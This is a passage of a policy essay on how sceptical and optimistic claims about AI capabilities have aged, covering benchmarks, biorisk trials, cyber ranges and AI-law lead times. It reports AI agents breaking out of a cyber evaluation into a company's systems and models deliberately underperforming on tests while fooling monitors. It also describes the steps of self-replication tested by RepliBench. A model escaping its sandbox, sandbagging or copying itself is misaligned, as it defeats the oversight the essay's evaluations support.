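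| MATH (contest problems) | 7% (early 2022) | 69.6% (June 2023) | Excludes systems that use a calculator or run code |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 49% (October 2024) | 97% (July 2026) | Some faulty problems, and some that models saw in training |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% (end of 2024) | 72.6% (end of 2025) | A version 2.0 has since appeared |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (end of 2024) | 40.7% (end of 2025) | Epoch AI corrected many problems in 2026 |
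| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest part) | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 50 problems at first, 43 in the corrected set |

All six scores rose steeply, but the table exaggerates how easily AI overcomes limits in general. Test designers want to distinguish one model from the next, so they have little reason to keep a test on which every model scores zero for years. They also prefer questions that software can mark automatically, and developers can use such questions to improve their models.

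The changes matter most for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the hardest problems had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. It is still fair to conclude that models fix software far better than in 2024, but a score of 97 per cent doesn't mean that they could fix 97 per cent of the faults in an ordinary company's code.

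### Claims that held, and forecasts that came too early

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has kept the best-known record of sceptical predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers found them very pessimistic at the time. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up "pretty well" and that where he was wrong, he had mostly been too optimistic.

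Several of Brooks's claims about robots have aged well. He predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) reported that nobody had yet shown a robot that could do even one of those tasks reliably. He also predicted that robots would not carry parcels from a van to inside the front door before 2028, and found no plausible demonstration of that either.

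Self-driving cars are the clearest case of experts being too optimistic. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) reviewed the dates that car executives had given in 2017 for driverless vehicles and found that they had missed every date that had passed by January 2025. He also counted eleven consecutive years in which Elon Musk had promised full self-driving for the following year.

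Driverless taxis now carry passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. But it relies on people who advise the cars remotely and on gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They sent so many requests for human confirmation that the replies slowed down, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

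Brooks has some advantages in judging his own predictions. He phrased many of them as "no earlier than" a given year, so they stay correct however late the event comes. He concedes this in his comments on human missions to Mars, where he now thinks his dates were wildly optimistic but expects to mark them as "not wrong". He also decides whether a predicted event has happened. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would exist before 2032, even in a restricted part of one major US city. Waymo appears to offer something close to that, but Brooks argues that it is not what people meant by driverless, because humans still intervene. He relaxed this standard for another prediction, that 50 large US cities would not have such services before 2028, but doing so did not change the result.

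He says he both did and did not see language models coming. He had predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023, but had no idea what it would be. That prediction would have been little help to a government that wanted to prepare for language models in 2018.

Doctors and AI researchers have been just as wrong about whole professions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously be better within five years. Brooks wrote in 2025 that the world needed more radiologists than ever, and that they used AI to spot things they would otherwise miss. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

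Some recent forecasts have been too fast by a smaller margin. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, estimated that real progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 12 months of the scenario's events would take about 18 months. Such a delay would give a government some extra time, but far less than the decades by which Minsky was wrong.

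The claims that failed quickly were mostly about on-screen tasks with answers that are easy to check. Those that held were mostly about machines in the physical world, or about replacing everyone in an occupation. One exception is revenue, a real-world outcome that grew faster than expected. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey, who were unusually bullish, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

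### Why collections of failed claims mislead

Journalists and researchers often collect statements about what AI will never do and point out how many have failed. In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* (2024), a journalist who had reported on AI for six years describes bookmarking confident claims that language models could not do some task, and finding that models could often do it soon afterwards. Experts used to tell her that machine learning would never be any use for programming, which became one of its strongest areas. She bookmarked particularly confident claims, so they are not a representative sample, and she did not draw a sweeping conclusion from them. She thought both sceptics and enthusiasts were far too sure of themselves.

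To know how often sceptics are wrong, we need to know how many claims they made, and they made very many. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched almost 250,000 papers published between January 2022 and March 2025 and found 14,648 that discuss limitations of language models. Many mention a limitation only briefly, to explain why the researchers tried a new method, and few say that it is permanent. Even so, a list of 100 failed claims from this literature would cover less than 1 per cent of the papers, and the claims in the rest might have aged much better or much worse.

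Events can refute a claim that AI will never do X, but they cannot confirm it, because AI might still do X later. Every "never" claim that has been settled is therefore a failed one, even if the sceptics were right about everything else. Claims that AI will do X by a certain year can turn out either way, so a tally that mixes the two kinds will make sceptics look worse than they are.

Enthusiasts' failed predictions are just as easy to select. Brooks's table of car executives' forecasts lists those he found noteworthy, from a year when hype about self-driving was at its height. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute chose its questions before anyone knew the answers and reported on all 38 that had resolved, which is a major reason to give its results more weight than any collection of quotations.

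### Why passing a test differs from doing the job

A good test score can be accurate and still be weak evidence that AI can do useful work. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 represents the performance of human experts. By the end of 2025 the best recorded score was 1.13, although that model had attempted only five of the seven problems. Beating the experts on RE-Bench doesn't show that AI can replace them, because the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

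Training can also raise a test score more than it improves general ability. Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3, but its score on Witness, an independent set of puzzles, was statistically tied with those of two other models. Kaliaperumal takes this as a sign that Anthropic had trained it on material similar to the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

People can disagree about whether AI has passed a test even when they see the same scores. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters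 on its test. That result seems to support Cowen's prediction.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute was comparing new models with people who had made their forecasts in 2024 and had not competed since. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, because "statistically indistinguishable" can also mean that there are too few data to reveal a difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a direct contest between people and machines, and an AI system came third. Luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions, so this result does not settle the matter either. But Silver's estimate of at least ten years already looks much too long.

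The gap between passing a test and doing a job can lead policymakers to overestimate or underestimate AI. A model that passes a medical exam may still be unable to run a clinic. A model may also be useful or harmful long before it can do everything a professional does, as radiologists' software and Waymo's taxis illustrate. Someone who says that AI "can't do the job" has to specify how much of the job matters for the rule under discussion.

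### What a fair test would need

A claim about what AI cannot do can be tested fairly only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong. "AI can't really do mathematics" is too vague. A better claim is "No AI system will score 90 per cent on this set of problems, without a calculator, by the end of 2027", to which a forecaster can attach a probability. The conditions have to be exact. In 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3 per cent on MATH, and people argued about whether that counted. The record was much lower under the rule against calculators that the test's creators had intended.

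Sceptics and enthusiasts should both supply questions. Someone has to choose the questions before the results are known and report on all of them. Neither side should mark its own predictions, which Brooks and *AI 2027* both did. If a claim compares machines with people, the people should take the test at about the same time as the machines and with the same information.

The organisers then need a scoring method that rewards forecasters for giving honest probabilities. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to an event that happens scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 50 per cent scores 0.25. Averaged over many questions, this score penalises overconfidence in either direction. The organisers should also score simple rules, such as "nothing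 will change" and "the trend will continue", because an expert's forecasts are useful only if they beat these rules.

The 2022 tournament meets most of these conditions, and its next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance, and the domain experts 9 per cent.

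## How have claims that AI is not yet dangerous aged?

People who want governments to prepare early also say that AI is not yet dangerous. In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, that even the most powerful AI models were "not yet capable enough" to pose catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. He also warned that capabilities could change quickly in the coming years, and that new ways of enhancing a model after training might undermine the claim.

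His claim still looks right for the models of 2024. For newer models, how well it has held depends on the field (biology, cybersecurity or autonomy) and on the kind of evidence. A model can do well on a test without giving real people much uplift, and it can give them uplift before anyone has used it to do harm.

### A virology test that a model passed early

On biological risk, Karnofsky relied on RAND's finding that language models gave teams no significant advantage in planning an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes RAND's exercise and an earlier one with students, neither of which tested whether a model could help someone do the laboratory work.

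The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model first beat people with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions in early 2024. In mid-2024, a model first beat experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Both results came before Karnofsky's paper, but they don't refute it, because answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying one out. In late 2024, models began to write feasible protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible.

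In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two American non-profits, published the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test that covers troubleshooting complicated virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most of them expected this to happen after 2030, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

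The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, which rose to 1.5 per cent when the institute asked them to suppose that AI had matched the top team of virologists.

Experts who expected the result after 2030 may have pictured a world in which AI was also far better at everything else and many more people had access to it. They might have given a lower risk estimate if they had known how early the result would come and how little else would have changed, so their estimates don't show that the risk rose fivefold in April 2025.

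A later survey supports this more cautious reading. After August 2025, when o3's result was already public, the institute asked another panel about a similar event in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3 per cent. If that panel had accepted the first panel's reasoning, its answer should have been nearer 1.5 per cent. The panels differed in makeup, and the second may have expected safeguards to offset some of the danger, so the comparison isn't decisive. Still, it is a reason not to quote 1.5 per cent as an estimate of today's risk.

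*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also reports that the first panel expected precautions to work. In a scenario in which AI let half of all non-experts make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, close to the baseline, if the models had safeguards and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates are also only judgements, from people whose forecasts of timing had just been wrong by five years or more.

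### What happened in a real laboratory

Karnofsky's paper describes the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would give determined people without relevant expertise basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody could run it safely, so he suggests approximating it with harmless materials.

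*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants had no instructor or protocol, so they had to find out how to do each task and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

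The main question was how many people would complete three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA correctly, and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6 per cent).

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure precisely the effect of AI on the whole sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI models making success much rarer or more than twice as common. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

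The partial results look somewhat better for AI. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, though the difference just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

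The chat records help explain the small effect. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, errors that a novice is unlikely to spot. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate the physical technique.

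The study's tasks were in some ways easier than an attacker's, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. They were harder in other ways, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

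In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. This was the same panel that gave the 0.3 per cent estimate of epidemic risk. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
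| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, overestimating how much good answers would improve laboratory work. Specialists had made the opposite mistake on the virology test, where they expected o3's score to come much later than it did. The superforecasters came closest on the laboratory result, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had predicted AI's test scores less accurately than domain experts. With groups this small, the differences between them could be partly luck.

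After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it, and the rest left it unchanged. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Respondents expected 7 per cent of people with AI models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Based on their answers, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

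Other studies have found larger effects, mostly on tasks outside the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited bioscience training could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they had a language model. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI also says that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in their cell task. Outsiders cannot tell why the results differ because AISI has published too little about its internal studies, including how a control group did.

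### Attacks on simulated networks

The change in cybersecurity has been faster and easier to measure. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year of experience. By 2025 the best models completed half, and one had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience.

But these are separate puzzles, and a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks.

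This finding soon went out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

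Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model then solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The claim that Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower had become false, though the model's name was the same.

Neither range had defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also began with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

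AISI also estimates how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, and AISI estimates the length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, such as 80 per cent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

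A revision this large matters to a government working out its lead time. Suppose officials worry about attacks eight times as long as those models can now manage. Reaching that length would take three doublings, or 24 months on the November estimate and about 14 months on the February one. An 18-month programme would be ready in time under the November estimate but late under the February one.

These figures are uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and most of the human completion times are expert estimates, not measurements. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, so they are too easy to measure its limit. AISI also restricts how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the comparison between models fair but makes all of them look weaker than they are.

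AISI had by then started building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a research company with much stronger security, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

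Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution about the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' systems, the network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud.

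Commenting on the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But the centre's Peter Haigh said, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports, that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

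### Could a model copy itself?

Karnofsky's paper was mainly about people misusing AI. A separate worry is that a model could escape human control, for example by copying itself to other computers over the internet. AISI uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to do this. Its four groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's trained parameters, acquiring computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running.

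AISI has tracked 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

A model that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks may have a lower chance than that of copying itself, because it would have to complete several steps in a row. If, for illustration, the job took four steps and the model had one try at each, with a 60 per cent chance of success, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. A real model could retry some steps, which would raise its chances, but it would also have to avoid detection. The test tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, often with imitations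 of services such as banks and cloud providers.

AISI designed RepliBench to show what models cannot do. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't copy itself in the real world, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could. A low score was therefore decent evidence for "not yet" in 2023. As scores rise, that evidence disappears, but the higher scores are not necessarily evidence of real danger. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself.

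A low score can also be misleading because a model might fail on purpose. When researchers told models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, some could do so while still doing well on harmless tasks, and sometimes fooled automated monitors. AISI had not caught a model doing this unprompted in its tests up to 2025, but its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing more complicated work.

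### When developers stopped saying "not yet"

Developers also announce when one of their models may have reached a capability threshold. One such threshold was OpenAI's "high" level for weapons in 2024, which covered a model that would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

The table shows when Anthropic or OpenAI first applied each of four levels. It draws on Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent (2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

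| Date | Model | Danger | Level | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | AI Safety Level 3 | Yes |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biological and chemical weapons | High | Yes |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | High | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Critical | No |

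A developer that makes a precautionary declaration has applied the safeguards without establishing that the model has the capability. Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, and OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These statements show that within eight months of Karnofsky's paper a leading developer was unwilling to say that his claim held for its own newest model, though they don't show that the claim had become false.

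Developers have conflicting incentives when they judge their own models. Declaring a model dangerous means adding safeguards, which take work and annoy customers, but it also advertises how powerful the model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what its Mythos models could do. For cybersecurity, AISI's ranges provide a check that does not depend on the developers' word.

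### From test scores to harm

The record of actual attacks provides very little evidence in biology. Cyber risk researchers can consult decades of data on past incidents, but the number of attempted sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is "effectively zero", according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The laboratory trial is better evidence, and it gives "not yet" limited support. The models of mid-2025 did not enable many novices to complete the core steps of building a virus in eight weeks. That result does not cover trained biologists, whom the trial excluded, or the models of late 2026.

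People have begun to use AI in real cyberattacks. The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases show that people have misused AI, but not how much the models helped, because the attackers may have used AI for only a small part of the work. AISI's ranges don't show this either, because they test models working alone, and AISI did not measure how much the models in its Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

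The sceptics Epoch AI describes have a fair point about harm on the largest scale. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe could have causes other than weak models, and the models that solved Zero Energy are stronger than either. Karnofsky's claim has aged fastest. Two years after he made it, it is no longer safe to assume that AI cannot break into a company's small, unmonitored network by itself, although its ability to carry out a catastrophic attack remains unproven.

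Uplift matters less for autonomy, because the worry is what a model does without a human attacker. AISI's trends report found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, and the models of 2025 still had difficulty with the later stages of copying. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They didn't need to copy themselves across the internet to do this, so a low score on self-replication would have been poor evidence that such a break-in was unlikely.

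## Does "not yet" justify waiting?

"AI can't do that yet" is true of some capabilities. Two computer scientists had argued years earlier about whether that is a reason to wait.

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he put the danger hundreds or even thousands of years away. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more text than any person could and still translated worse. He also said the problem was so distant that he didn't "know how to productively work on that". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he repeated the Mars comparison at a conference that March.

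Stuart Russell, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in 2019 with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say how long it would take. Russell also thought Ng had picked the wrong analogy, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He compared their effort to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

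Russell answers Ng's point about distance, but his asteroid analogy is weaker against Ng's point about productive work. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and date of impact, whereas someone drafting AI rules in 2015 would have had to guess what the dangerous systems would look like, and could easily have guessed wrong. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, notes that today's systems are much harder to inspect than simpler decision-making software, but don't seem to maximise a single goal in the naive way that some early warnings assumed. Ng's doubt therefore points to a real drawback of starting early, which is considered below as the chance that a preparation fits the problem.

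Russell's argument about timing challenges the hidden premise of the "not yet" objection, that a government can still respond in time once a capability appears. If N is the noticing delay, L the lead time and H the time from the capability's appearance to serious harm, waiting is adequate only if

N + L ≤ H.

If the condition fails, the government has to begin work before the capability exists, whether it arrives next year or in 2050. Russell later made the point more briefly in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, asking of general-purpose AI and the means of making it safe, "which happens first?"

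### Noticing takes longer than measuring

N is easy to underestimate because a government has to agree that a danger exists as well as detect it. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this agreement would never come in time for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability).

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* builds on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone responded to the smoke, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did. Yudkowsky thinks people stay in their seats because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable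 to leave. He expected no such alarm for general AI, only signs that are "always going to be arguable". MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his forecast that, "in the best case", people who wait will act too late to help much.

He also doubted that experts could give a useful warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A survey of 352 machine-learning researchers is better evidence about experts in general than these two famous mistakes. One group estimated that it would take 121 years to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked about every *task* instead, said 44 years.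 A reader commenting on the essay suggested that the gap arose partly because the first group had just given dates for individual jobs and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. Even so, a government could hardly decide which decade to start work in from forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on the wording of the question.

Katja Grace, who led that survey, disagreed with Yudkowsky about alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. In her view, people rarely escape danger because of an alarm. They act as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few brave people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it, though she admitted that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

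Events since then fit parts of both accounts. People can argue about what the Zero Energy result shows. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated it as a warning, while one of the centre's own officials stressed the test's limits. But the European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on advanced AI without a catastrophe or an agreed alarm, much as Grace would expect.

Yudkowsky was also writing about general AI, which has no accepted test. A narrower capability, such as completing a particular kind of cyberattack, is easier to measure. Officials can settle some of the argument beforehand by agreeing which result would count, and N then shrinks towards the time testing takes.

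### How long three AI laws took

Lead times are easier to measure, at least for laws. State senator Scott Wiener introduced his second AI safety bill, SB 53, in the California Senate on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its effective date as 1 January 2026, just under 12 months after it was introduced.

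But SB 53 was a second attempt. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* traces it to February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047. The veto of that bill and Newsom's working group came before SB 53, as California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. Counted from SB 1047, the lead time was about 23 months. The shorter figure is a fair estimate of how fast a legislature can move once it has already debated the issue and commissioned the research. SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, which probably helped.

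New York's RAISE Act took longer, about 22 months from introduction to effect. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates its introduction to 5 March 2025. The legislature passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records that a bill making significant changes followed within three weeks. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026).

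The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act, which covers far more than frontier models, took over three years to pass. Its full lead time is longer because companies and regulators need time to prepare after a law passes.

These are lead times for laws that succeeded. A bill that dies in committee never produces a response, and Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But none of the three legislatures was responding to an emergency. A frightened legislature could move much faster, although Winter and Bullock expect rules written in a panic to be clumsy and too harsh. The two state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, but if a response needs laboratories or specialist staff, a government also has to build or hire those.

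### How long before harm

H is the hardest of the three to estimate. One useful marker is the date when anyone can download a model with the capability. Edwards and Emberson estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI, May 2026).

Harm could come sooner than that. Customers can misuse a closed model as soon as it is on sale, thieves can steal its parameters, and a developer's own agents can cause damage before release, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It could also come years later or never, because an attacker may still lack materials or practical skill, as most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did, or because nobody may try. The four-month figure is for models in general, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly.

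The table compares the lead times above with three possible values of H, assuming that officials need two months to confirm the capability and only then start drafting.

| Pace of the response | Harm after 4 months | Harm after 2 years | Harm after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone (12 months) | 10 months late | 10 months early | 46 months early |
| RAISE Act (22 months) | 20 months late | Just in time | 36 months early |
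| SB 1047 to SB 53 (23 months) | 21 months late | 1 month late | 35 months early |
| EU AI Act (over 36 months, to pass) | Over 34 months late | Over 14 months late | Less than 22 months early |

If harm comes five years after a capability appears, governments can wait for the capability and still act in time at any of these speeds, so long as the EU's rules apply within 22 months of passing. If harm comes after four months, none of these speeds is fast enough, and a government working at New York's pace would have to begin at least 18 months before the capability appears, when critics could truthfully say that AI can't do it yet.

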